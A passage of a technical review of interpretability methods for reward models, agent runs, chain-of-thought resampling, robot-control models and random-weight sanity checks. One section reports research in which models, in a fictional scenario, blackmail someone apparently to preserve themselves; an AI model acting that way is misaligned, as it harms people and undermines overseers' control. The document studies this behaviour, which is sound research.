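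This flaw did little harm in a new grid world with goals in both corners. The learned reward there was about 0 at a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, while the true reward was 1 at a goal and 0 elsewhere. Agents trained on the learned reward still earned almost as much true reward as agents trained on the true reward itself, presumably because reaching a goal was still the best option. The flaw would matter in a world with an object that deletes all the goals, because an agent trained on the learned reward would go straight to that object.

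The result was similar in the Atari game Seaquest. An occlusion map showed that the learned reward depended mainly on the score display, and hiding the display made the reward much noisier. Yet with the display hidden, an agent trained on the learned reward still scored 540 points, which was 58% of what an agent trained on the true reward scored, compared with 41% when the display was visible.

Michaud and colleagues conclude that saliency methods go wrong by treating every change in output as equally important. Multiplying all rewards by 100 makes the gradients 100 times larger but doesn't change the best behaviour. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may barely change the rewards, but it can send the agent somewhere else. Handmade counterfactuals have the same limitation and take time to construct. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*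 (2024) automates this.

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, make use of the equivalence instead. Before inspecting a reward, they rewrite it as a simpler one that ranks all behaviours in the same way:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here action a leads from state s to state s′, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Φ can be any function of the state. Over a whole episode, the Φ(s′) of each step cancels the −Φ(s) of the next, so the total changes only by −Φ of the starting state. The starting state doesn't depend on the agent's actions, just as a prompt doesn't depend on the response, so this term has the same role as c(x).

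Suppose a corridor has squares 1, 2 and 3, the only reward is 1 for entering square 3, and there is no discount. Let Φ be −2, −1 and 0 for the three squares, and add the change in Φ to the reward for each move. Moving from 1 to 2 now earns 1, moving back earns −1, and moving from 2 to 3 earns 2. Every route from square 1 to square 3 earns 3 instead of 1, so the best behaviour is the same. But a map of the new reward shows a nonzero value on every move, and a viewer could mistake these values for separate goals.

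Jenner and Gleave search for the Φ that makes the rewards as sparse or as smooth as possible. In a 10 × 10 grid world, this recovered something close to the original reward even after they had disguised it with a random Φ. It worked less well on learned rewards. One learned from preference comparisons still looked very noisy afterwards, though the goal tended to be somewhat easier to see. The method reliably removes disguises of this form, so the remaining noise is probably error in the learned reward. However, a real agent may behave differently under equivalent rewards, because they have the same best behaviour but can be easier or harder to learn from.

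### Scoring every one-word answer

When the prompt stays the same, c(x) is the same for every response, so a ranking of responses needs no baseline. For example, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the answer. Models built on Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Gemma have about 256,000.

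A raw score of 0 means little on its own. On the tokens that all the models share, the average score was −30.4 in one model and +16.6 in another. A score of 0 would therefore be almost nine standard deviations above average in the first and more than five below average in the second.

The models' rankings can be compared, and they differed. Forms of "love" came first in one model and "freedom" in another from the same developer. More common words tended to score higher, and this effect remained significant in five of the ten models after controlling for how positive a word is. In a separate test, Christian and colleagues compared the models' rankings with those from a website where users had ranked more than 7,000 people, things and concepts. "Black people" came about 203rd in the users' ranking but had an average rank of 6,591 in the models. This may be because identity groups often appear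 in training responses that judges rejected as harmful.

Comparisons between prompts need more care. Christian and colleagues also asked for the worst thing ever, and found that the ranking of answers wasn't simply the reverse of the ranking for the greatest thing. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change their order, so this finding holds whatever the constant is. But they also note that the best answers to the "worst" question score lower than the best answers to the "greatest" question. In one model, the top three-token answers their search found scored +4.555 for "worst" and +9.445 for "greatest". Training doesn't fix the level of scores for either prompt, so this gap may have nothing to do with the answers.

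One-token answers are also unusual inputs. Many of the tokens are fragments of code or parts of words, and judges have probably never compared these as answers to such a question. The method finds striking errors, but it doesn't show why a model prefers one full paragraph to another.

### Editing a response until the preference flips

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) explains the comparison itself for ordinary responses. The method starts with a pair of responses, one of which the reward model prefers. GPT-4o then writes 15 worse versions of the preferred response and 15 better versions of the other, each changing one attribute, such as helpfulness, harmlessness or length. Each edited response is compared with the other original. If the preference reverses, the attribute mattered for this choice, and if not, it mattered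 less. The test uses only the order of two scores for the same prompt, so c(x) can't affect it.

On two sets of short conversations, the method found a reversing edit for each response in 69% and 80% of comparisons. Two methods that didn't target attributes did so in at most 26%. On a third set with much longer responses, the method's rate fell to 33%, and many comparisons there have a reversing edit for only one of the two responses.

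A single comparison can hide differences between reward models. In one case, a user wanted information about the owner of a phone number, and two reward models preferred the response that protected the owner's privacy. Making this response less appropriate or less assertive was enough to reverse one model's preference. The other model's preference reversed only when the edit concerned sensitivity or informativeness, which suggests that it had detected the privacy problem. The method also exposed a fault in the second model, whose reward rose when the preferred response in an example about betting on dog fights was made disrespectful to the user. Jiang and colleagues found a similar preference in two models with 8 billion parameters.

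The method assumes the independence condition again, that GPT-4o can change one attribute and leave the others alone, but a less helpful answer is often shorter too. The share of edits that reverse a preference also depends on how close the original scores were. If they differ by 0.1, almost any edit may reverse the preference, but if they differ by 5, even a large edit may not. Also reporting how much the score difference changes would separate these cases, and Jiang and colleagues use these changes to choose representative examples.

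### One vector in place of a vocabulary

Tools that look inside language models usually end with the unembedding. A reward model has none, so these tools fail or return meaningless token scores. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, presents a software library that rebuilds them around the vector w that produces the reward:

r = w · h_final + b

Since the final state h_final is the sum of the embedding and every component's output, multiplying each output by w gives that component's contribution to the reward. The reward version of the logit lens multiplies the state after each layer by w instead of by the unembedding.

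To compare two responses to the same prompt, the library subtracts one response's contributions from the other's. This removes the offset b, and removes c(x) from the total. But the formula treats the final normalisation as part of w, which is exact only if the normalisation's divisor is constant, and the two responses can have different divisors.

Nadaf tested the library on two 8-billion-parameter reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, using about 695 pairs of responses. In Skywork, the difference in score between the preferred and rejected responses reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the layers. In ArmoRM, it reached that point earlier, at 64% to 78%, and the point varied more between pairs. The last feed-forward block was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs in every category for which Nadaf reports the count.

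Nadaf then checked whether each component's contribution predicts the effect of patching, which replaces the component's activations on the preferred response with those from the rejected one. The table gives the rank correlation between the sizes of the contributions and the sizes of the patching effects across 64 components.

| Category | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
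| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

For helpfulness in Skywork, the last three feed-forward blocks contributed most, led by the final one with 5.60 points. Patching had the largest effects in the first two feed-forward blocks, at 30.31 and 11.53 points, and almost no effect in the late blocks.

Each correlation comes from one pair of responses, the first in its category, so each model's average covers three pairs. This is enough to show that the two measures can disagree badly, but not how often they do. Nadaf explains the disagreement by redundancy, meaning that parallel paths compensate when a late block changes. This is hard to accept for the last block, because no component comes after it and only normalisation could offset a change of 5.60 points.

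### Responses of different lengths

Another possible explanation is how the library pairs the two responses. It copies activations position by position over the length that both texts share, but the model computes the reward from the last token. If the preferred response is longer, its last token keeps its original activation. No attention layer follows the last feed-forward block to carry changes from other positions to the last token, so patching that block in this case has exactly zero effect, however much the block contributes to the reward.

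If the preferred response is shorter, its last token receives a vector from the middle of the other response. Even responses of equal length may not line up. "No, it is unsafe" and "It is unsafe, yes" have different words at almost every position. Patching an early layer then mixes one sentence's words into the other's, which may damage the input more than it transfers a preference. The 30.31-point effect fits this reading, since the average gap between two responses in Skywork's helpfulness pairs was only 6.4.

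Activation patching in GPT-2 avoided the problem by using prompts that differed in a single name. Preference data rarely contains such pairs, but researchers can create them by editing one word of a response. They can also restrict the swap to the last token of each response, which would give the last block a fair test. This would still miss information that earlier positions pass on in later layers.

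Attributing reward to words doesn't require matching positions across two responses if each response has its own set of word scores. Suppose response A has a reward of 3, response B has 1, and a reference response to the same prompt has 0.5. The scores for A's words add up to 2.5 and those for B's words add up to 0.5, so the totals differ by 2, as the rewards do. Changing the reference doesn't change this difference, but it can change the score of each word.

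Sparse autoencoders avoid the problem in a similar way, because the same latents are available for both responses. *IR³* (2026) uses one to produce a "scorecard" that splits a single response's reward into a sum of terms, each a latent's activation times its weight in the reward. Suppose a latent for politeness contributes 6 points to response A and a latent for a correct citation contributes 1. Politeness dominates A's scorecard, but if it also contributes 6 points to response B, it doesn't affect the preference between them. Subtracting B's scorecard from A's would cancel the politeness terms.

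*SteerRM* (2026) finds latents by comparison. It generates pairs of responses that differ in formatting or style, identifies the latents that respond to the difference, and suppresses them when the model scores new responses. This kind of correction works only for biases with a simple internal form. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that biases concerning length, flattery and overconfidence persist in five strong reward models, and that linear correction works for only some biases.

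### Rewards with several objectives

ArmoRM computes 19 scores for different kinds of objectives, and a small network sets their weights for each prompt, so the model has no single vector w. By default, the library uses the average of the 19 directions, which Nadaf describes as an approximation for aggregate analyses.

Such an average can favor the wrong response. Suppose a model has two objectives, detail and brevity, and response A beats B by 2 points on detail but loses by 3 on brevity. For a prompt that asks for a full explanation, the weights might be 0.9 and 0.1, which gives A a lead of 1.5. Equal weights put A behind by 0.5. An explanation along the average direction would account for a preference for B, although the model prefers A.

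Nadaf measured how closely the directions for six concepts, such as agreement and verbosity, align with the reward direction. The highest cosine similarity was 0.340 in Skywork and 0.080 in ArmoRM. ArmoRM's result may be lower partly because its reward direction is an average over 19 objectives, which could hide a strong link between a concept and one of them. The library can also return the 19 directions separately, so researchers can check for such links.

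Comparing responses to the same prompt helps here too. ArmoRM's weights depend only on the prompt, so responses A and B share them, and a researcher could use those weights to combine the 19 directions into one for that pair. A different prompt would need a new combined direction.

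## Explaining a run of many steps

Most of the methods described so far assume one input, one output and a fixed function between them. The model inside an agent satisfies this assumption at each step, but the run as a whole doesn't, because every action changes the inputs that follow:

action = model(history)

observation = environment(state, action)

new history = history + action + observation

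Suppose a shopping agent searches for the wrong product and then puts the first result in the basket. An attribution for the second action may correctly point to the item's place at the top of the list, but it can't show that the list came from an earlier mistake.

### Heat maps of Atari games

Researchers who trained agents to play Atari games often explained the agents' behaviour with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect the next move. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that used such maps as evidence. Of these, 40 offered a reason for the agent's behaviour, but only three came with any further experimental evidence.

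The researchers tested such claims by changing the state of the game and letting the game redraw the screen. Saliency methods usually blur or mask pixels instead, which can produce screens the game would never draw.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. According to a well-known claim, agents learn to aim the ball at a tunnel through the bricks, and saliency maps do highlight the area around tunnels. If the claim is right, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the bricks shift sideways, but it faded when the tunnel moved left and grew stronger when the tunnel moved right. Mirroring the ball, paddle and bricks together also changed the pattern. The agent therefore doesn't treat all tunnels alike, though it may still aim at tunnels in familiar places. The test measured changes in the maps but not where the agent moved the paddle.

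In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes lowered the agent's reward, by different amounts, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was at most 0.274. The maps correctly showed that the agent used the score, but they gave almost no indication of how much its play depended on it.

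The last claim was that the agent notices enemies when they come close. In 1,000 recorded frames, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency ranged from −0.298 to 0.119 across five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlation stayed between −0.063 and 0.039, so distance had practically no effect on saliency.

The experiments cover two games and one type of agent, so they don't show how many of the 46 published claims are false. But they support the paper's advice to use saliency maps to form hypotheses, then test those hypotheses by experiment.

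### Comparing feature scores with execution logs

Language-model agents leave a log of their actions and observations that a person or another model can read. Chaduvula and colleagues compared attribution with reviews of such logs. They began with the static task of deciding whether a job advertisement is for an IT position. When they perturbed the data, the feature rankings for a logistic regression on word frequencies were stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.86. The average for a small convolutional network was 0.61.

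They then collected runs from two agent benchmarks, one with 50 airline customer-service tasks and one with 33 web tasks. GPT-5 served as the judge. It read the log of each run and decided whether the agent had violated each of six written requirements, called rubrics:

- act in line with the user's goal
- keep to a coherent plan
- choose suitable tools
- call tools correctly
- keep track of the current state
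- notice errors and recover from them

The judge assessed each run without information about whether it had succeeded. On the airline tasks, it found state-tracking errors 2.7 times as often in failed runs (52.6%) as in successful ones (19.4%). Agents succeeded in 37.5% of runs with such an error and 73.5% of runs without one.

These figures come from few runs. They correspond to 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, although the paper elsewhere counts 22 failures and 28 successes. On the web tasks, state-tracking errors were slightly less common in failed runs than in successful ones, but only two runs succeeded. The judge also flagged incorrect tool calls more often in successful airline runs (45.2%) than in failed ones (31.6%), so a violation isn't necessarily a cause of failure.

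For the attribution side of the comparison, Chaduvula and colleagues reduced each airline run to the judge's six yes-or-no verdicts, trained a logistic regression to predict success from those verdicts, and explained the regression with SHAP. SHAP ranked the user's goal, state tracking and correct tool calls as the most important features overall. The researchers conclude that attribution can summarize many runs but can't locate the violated constraint in a particular failure.

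The comparison isn't fair, because the judge read every action and observation, whereas SHAP received six binary features summarizing the run and explained a model other than the agent. Those features don't record when anything happened, so no method could have used them to find the faulty step. The judge's diagnoses are also untested, because the researchers didn't rerun any agent with the supposed error corrected.

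### Two ways to delete an observation

A fairer test would apply attribution to the same log by deleting one observation and measuring the effect on success. But the tester would then have to decide what happens to the later steps.

Imagine an agent that buys printer cartridges and succeeds 90% of the time. It looks up the customer's printer model, searches for a matching cartridge, puts it in the basket and places the order. Suppose we delete the observation that contains the printer model. If we keep the later steps as logged and let the agent repeat only its last action, success stays at 90%, because the search query already includes the model and the right cartridge is in the basket. If we regenerate everything after the deletion, the agent has to guess what to search for, and success falls to 20%.

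The frozen version gives the observation a score of 0, and the regenerated version gives it 0.7. Both scores are correct because freezing the later steps measures the observation's direct effect on the last action, while regenerating them measures its total effect, including its influence on the search. A developer who wants to know whether the agent needs the lookup should use the total effect.

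The frozen score isn't always the smaller one. Suppose the agent also reads the delivery address early on but uses it only when it places the order:

| Deleted observation | Success with later steps frozen | Success with later steps regenerated |
|---|---|---|
| Printer model | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Delivery address | 0.1 | 0.85 |

With frozen steps, the agent has no address to enter. With regenerated steps, it usually notices the gap and looks the address up again.

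*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) uses a mixed version that changes one of a chatbot's replies and regenerates the later ones, but keeps the user's recorded messages. The user might have responded differently to the changed reply, so this measures only part of the total effect.

Editing the history can also make it inconsistent with the state of the world. If the agent has already ordered the wrong cartridge and someone corrects only the log, the shop's database still contains the wrong order. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that measuring the total effect of such an error requires going back to a point before the error, or changing the history and the state together.

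### Resampling a chain of thought

The written reasoning of a language model raises the same choice, because the model reads each sentence it has written before it writes the next. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied 20 solutions to ten difficult maths problems by a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. To measure a sentence's total effect, they generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that started just before it, then compared the final answers:

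importance = D_KL[answers without the sentence ‖ answers with it]

D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The researchers counted only replacements with a different meaning, because the comparison would reveal little if the model wrote the same thing again.

Earlier studies instead interrupted the model after each sentence and forced it to answer, and by that measure calculations mattered most. With resampling, the most important sentences were those that set out a plan or expressed doubt, such as "Wait, I made a mistake". This is probably because once the model has chosen a formula, it does much the same calculation each time it starts again.

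In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. In sentence 13, the model decided to convert the number to decimal, and the share of continuations that reached the correct answer rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer immediately did not reveal the importance of this sentence, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

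Bogdan and colleagues also measured direct effects. They left the text as it was, blocked all attention to one sentence and recorded how the predictions for each later sentence changed. The correlation with the resampling results averaged only 0.20, or 0.34 for pairs of sentences fewer than five apart. Some of the disagreement is sampling noise, and blocking attention puts the model in a condition unlike its training, but the two procedures also measure different effects.

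A resampled chain can bring back a deleted idea later, just as the agent can look up the address again. A follow-up paper, *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), resampled repeatedly until the idea stayed away, using a fictional scenario where models blackmail someone, apparently to preserve themselves. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the decision (a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

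The result for plans partly follows from the setup, since a chain that never returns to a blackmail plan is unlikely to end in blackmail. The result for self-preservation doesn't have this problem. It shows that the sentences about self-preservation had little effect, though a motive the model never writes down could still influence it.

Macar and colleagues also found that the result depends on the choice of replacement text, much as it does on the choice of baseline. Inserting handwritten sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concerns had almost no effect on the decision. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail entirely.

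### Which step caused the failure?

Developers often want to know which single step made a run fail. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together. Three experts labeled the decisive errors by reading the logs, without testing whether correcting those steps would have made the runs succeed. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

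The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the responsible agent and step. Showing it the whole log at once worked best for identifying the agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%, compared with about 21% for random guessing. Showing it one step at a time worked best for identifying the step, but accuracy was only 14.2%, compared with about 12% for random guessing. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy in identifying the step was close to zero.

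The one-step-at-a-time method works better with newer models. In tests reported in *DeFA* (2026), it found the exact step in 22% to 27% of cases with three 2026 models, and came within three steps in about 60%. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes other methods, which use more elaborate prompts or train a dedicated model.

However, higher agreement with labels may not mean better diagnosis. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines 596 failed runs on airline and retail tasks, checking after each step whether the correct remaining actions could still produce the desired result. The answer changed from yes to no in only 66 of the runs. Many of the others probably failed because the agent left something undone, so they have no single step at which success became impossible.

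With conventional labels, rules that used only a step's position in the log reached an accuracy of up to 0.964. On the 66 failures with a verified decisive step, they reached 0.442, barely above the 0.425 expected from random guessing.

Who&When Pro, a larger successor, contains 12,326 failures with known causes. According to *ReCast* (2026), each was made by inserting one error into a successful run, and was kept only if the run then failed. This gives better evidence that the labels are correct, but an inserted error may be easier to spot than one an agent makes naturally.

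### Rerunning from a chosen step

Several 2026 methods rerun the agent instead of relying on a reader's judgement. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) keeps all steps before step k, lets the agent choose step k again and runs it to the end many times. Shah scores the step by how much the failure rate drops.

This score can blame an irrelevant early step as much as the step that mattered, a flaw that Shah demonstrates and tries to correct. Suppose only step 2 of a three-step run matters, and the agent gets it wrong half the time. In a failed run, redoing step 2 lowers the failure rate from 1 to 0.5. Redoing the irrelevant step 1 has the same effect, because the agent then has to redo step 2 as well. Redoing step 3 changes nothing. Shah therefore blames the latest step that still has a clear effect, which here is step 2, the correct one.

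That rule can miss the original mistake. If an agent orders the wrong cartridge and later passes up a chance to cancel, redoing the later step may still save the run, so the rule selects the missed cancellation. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the error is the order, because it is the earliest one that could be corrected. Which answer is more useful depends on whether the developer wants to prevent mistakes or improve recovery. Shah also provides Shapley values for failures that require two mistakes together, but has so far tested the methods only on artificial models with known causes.

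Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use reruns to score the models that make the diagnoses. An agent fails a task in a simulated back office. A second model reads the log and proposes one replacement action at one step. The researchers restore the state before that step, carry out the new action and let the original agent continue five times. They do the same with the agent's original action as a placebo:

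repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

The placebo matters because agents sometimes succeed on a second try even when nothing is changed. When the researchers replayed the original action at a random step, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

On 62 failures, Grok 4.7 had the highest repair of the 13 models, at 51.3 percentage points, but none of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Scoring the models by agreement with the step that most other models chose would have moved GPT-6 Astra from eighth place to first.

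A successful repair doesn't identify a unique cause of the failure. In one run, the agent had sent an incomplete email at step 43. Nine models rewrote the email, and at least four of the five continuations succeeded each time. Two others instead made the agent look up an order at step 34, and three of five continuations succeeded. Diagnosing failures well afterward also didn't guarantee supervising well. GPT-6.1 Sol repaired 45.2 points when it saw the whole failed run, but only 30.6 when it had to intervene without knowing how the run would end.

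Rerunning part of a run requires an accurate copy of the earlier state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of an environment whose tools fail at random. Copies restored from the same state always behaved identically, but they differed from the original run for 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time and for 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states omitted the position in the random number sequence, and including it removed every difference. The test used a fixed script instead of a language model, and the final result never changed, so the effect on real agents is unknown. Canale and Soulis guard against such errors by checking that the rerun reproduces every recorded observation exactly.

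Similar calculations also help to train agents. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) surveys 56 methods for dividing a run's reward among its parts, including some that leave out one turn at a time. These methods are meant to improve training, so one can be useful even if its scores would be a poor explanation of the run.

### Concepts inside robot-control models

Some methods for explaining single predictions also work on systems that act over time. Vision-language-action models control robots using camera images and written instructions. Developers usually start with a vision-language model and train it further to output movements as special action tokens.

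Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, applied a technique from language models to two of them, OpenVLA and π0. The output of a feed-forward block is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

feedforward(x) = Σ_i a_i(x) w_i

The activation a_i depends on the input, but the vector w_i doesn't. As with the logit lens, applying the unembedding to each w_i gives a list of the tokens it makes more likely. A vector that makes words such as "fast" and "quick" more likely might represent speed.

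This could easily have failed, because π0 outputs only movements. The researchers compared π0 with the image-and-text model it came from. They picked ten vectors at random from each layer and looked for a pattern among the 30 tokens that scored highest for each vector. Recognisable patterns were about equally common in both models, so training on robot movements had not erased them.

To test whether the concepts affect behaviour, Häon and colleagues set the activations of selected groups of vectors to a constant while OpenVLA controlled a simulated robot in ten tasks. The arm moved 27.73% further on average with "fast" vectors than with "slow" ones, though the size of the effect varied widely between settings. For "up" vectors, the average displacement was 0.086 in late layers and 0.007 in early ones. The researchers also steered a physical robot arm with π0, after fine-tuning the model on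 demonstrations of the tasks.

The technique suits these models because they inherit their vocabulary and residual stream from a language model, and the claim it is used to make, that certain vectors encourage faster or higher movement, is about a single step. Häon and colleagues tested this claim over whole runs, in which each movement changed the next camera image. To find out why a robot dropped a toy, someone would still have to restore an earlier state and let the robot try again.

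## Tests for a mismatch of assumptions

Häon and colleagues checked whether a model's concepts remained after training on robot movements. Researchers apply many methods to new kinds of model without such a check, although most structural assumptions take little effort to test.

### From the question to the method

A sensible order has four steps:

1. Write down the question as a prediction that an experiment could contradict.
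2. List what the method needs from the data and the model.
3. Test each item on the list on the target model.
4. Run the whole method on a case with a known answer.

A test needs a question whose answer anyone can check, such as "Would the classifier still call this review positive without the word 'superb'?" "Which words matter to this classifier?" is too vague, because almost any answer would fit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends stating which kinds of explanation the researchers considered and how they measured error. Researchers who search only for small circuits, for example, can't count the small size of the circuit they find as a discovery.

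A method's formula is a good guide to what the method needs. Anything the formula requires that the model doesn't supply, such as a baseline, a replacement word or a matching position, involves an assumption. It makes sense to test these items individually before testing the whole method, because a failed item shows what to repair, while a failure of the whole method doesn't show which part caused it.

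Most of the four steps come from published work, but their order is a proposal, and nobody has tested whether the full sequence catches more errors than the steps do separately. In the table, "established" means researchers already use the test to judge explanations. "Proposal" means the test follows from theory, or researchers have run it to study a model but not as a routine check.

| Assumption | Test on the target model | Result that counts as failure | Status |
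|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: a reference value stands for absence | Recompute the scores with two or three other baselines | A score that the claim relies on changes sign or loses its high rank | Established |
| Independence: one feature can change alone | Fill gaps with values from the whole dataset (marginal), then with values that fit the context (conditional) | The rankings disagree, and the question doesn't favour either | Established for tables, proposal for text |
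| Additivity: contributions add up | Duplicate a token, or delete several, and compare the change in output with the sum of the scores | The error is as large as the effect in the claim | Deletion established, duplication a proposal |
| Locality: a position describes its own input | Measure how much of a position's vector comes from its own token or patch | Other positions contribute more at the places the map highlights | Established |
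| An SAE may treat tokens as independent draws | Compare the activations with an artificial series whose statistics stay constant along the text | The number of dimensions rises along the text only in the real activations | Proposal |
| The output means something on its own | Add a constant to the reward that depends only on the prompt | The explanation of a preference changes | Proposal |
| The scores predict what the model does | Change high-scoring and low-scoring parts and rerun the model | The scores predict the effects no better than random scores do | Established |
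| The result depends on what the model learned | Repeat the analysis on the same architecture with random weights | The result looks the same or scores as well | Established |

A failed test doesn't always rule out the method. If a score depends on the baseline, the researcher can state which baseline was used. If adding a constant to a reward changes its explanation, the researcher can explain the difference between two rewards instead. The tests can also mislead. Text with a duplicated word is unusual, so a strange result may come from the model's unfamiliarity with such text rather than a lack of additivity. Repeating the test with a sentence that naturally restates an earlier one would help show which explanation is right.

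### Controls with random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noticed that some saliency maps look much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a photograph without using a classifier. They proposed two tests. The first replaces a network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down, and compares the map at each stage with the original. The second trains the same architecture on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of a normally trained network.

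Maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU, gave almost the same map however many layers the researchers randomised. Integrated gradients and gradient × input had mixed results. Their maps for the image classifier Inception v3 still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when the researchers ignored the signs of the scores, but fell to about zero almost immediately when they included them. Both methods multiply by the input, which doesn't depend on the weights, so the image remains visible in the map. Someone who judged these maps by eye could easily accept one from a broken network.

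The weight test has since become a common check for new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to the maps of a new type of image transformer.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the outcome depends on the images. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network's map should highlight it and a random network's map may do the same. Similar maps are therefore not evidence against the method. They built tasks in which the right map differs from the obvious one. In one task, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for an untrained one. The evidence consists mainly of example images, but it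 is enough to show that a control needs inputs for which trained and untrained networks should produce different maps.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need the same control. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. For 100 latents per SAE, another language model wrote a description of each latent and then used it to judge which tokens activate that latent. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and random networks. Scores fell to about chance only in another control, which gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

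In a random network, every word still has its own fixed vector, so a latent can respond to a single word and have an accurate description. Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased with depth in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones, a difference that the description scores did not show. The gap in description scores between trained and random networks was also wider in small models, so the control's result varies with model size.

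In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model but randomised part of the SAE. They fixed the encoder or the decoder at random values, or let the decoder's directions turn only a limited distance from a random start. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability (fully trained SAEs scored 0.90), 0.69 for detecting concepts with a few latents (0.72 for fully trained) and 0.73 for targeted edits to the model (0.72 for fully trained). In the third version, the directions could turn by up to 37 degrees. That is a large turn in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where random directions are almost perpendicular, so this version could still learn a good deal. Even so, if a fully trained SAE scores only slightly differently from this version on a benchmark, the benchmark is poor evidence that the fully trained SAE has found the model's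 own features.

How much better than a random network is good enough? *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* answers with a significance test:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, so 20 are enough to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper applied the test to probes on BERT, using 100 random networks. For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer performed well above chance, but none performed significantly better than probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers performed significantly better than those on the random networks.

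The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already present in the word embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. To find out what the later layers add, a researcher can keep the trained embeddings and randomise only those layers. In the paper's test of this kind, which used probes for the coordinates of places in Pythia-160M, the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones.

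### Systems with a known answer

Researchers can check a method for false positives by running it on a random network, but they need a system they already understand to check whether it detects structure that is present.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers. The chip has 3,510 transistors, and engineers know what all of them do. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

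"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes disabling a simulated chip's transistors one at a time and checking whether each of three video games still started. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that only some of the games need when they start. The ablation results were correct, but a researcher could easily misinterpret them as evidence that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong.

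Other methods gave similarly mixed results. Some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but none of the five examples had a direct role in setting it. A statistical method for tracing influence between regions correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. But it missed the influence in the other direction for Pitfall, and for Donkey Kong it wrongly detected communication between two independent parts of the decoder. Jonas and Kording note that the ablations would have been more informative with programs that repeat a single operation, so the problem lay partly in the choice of behaviour, as it does when someone tests a language model's components on one kind of prompt.

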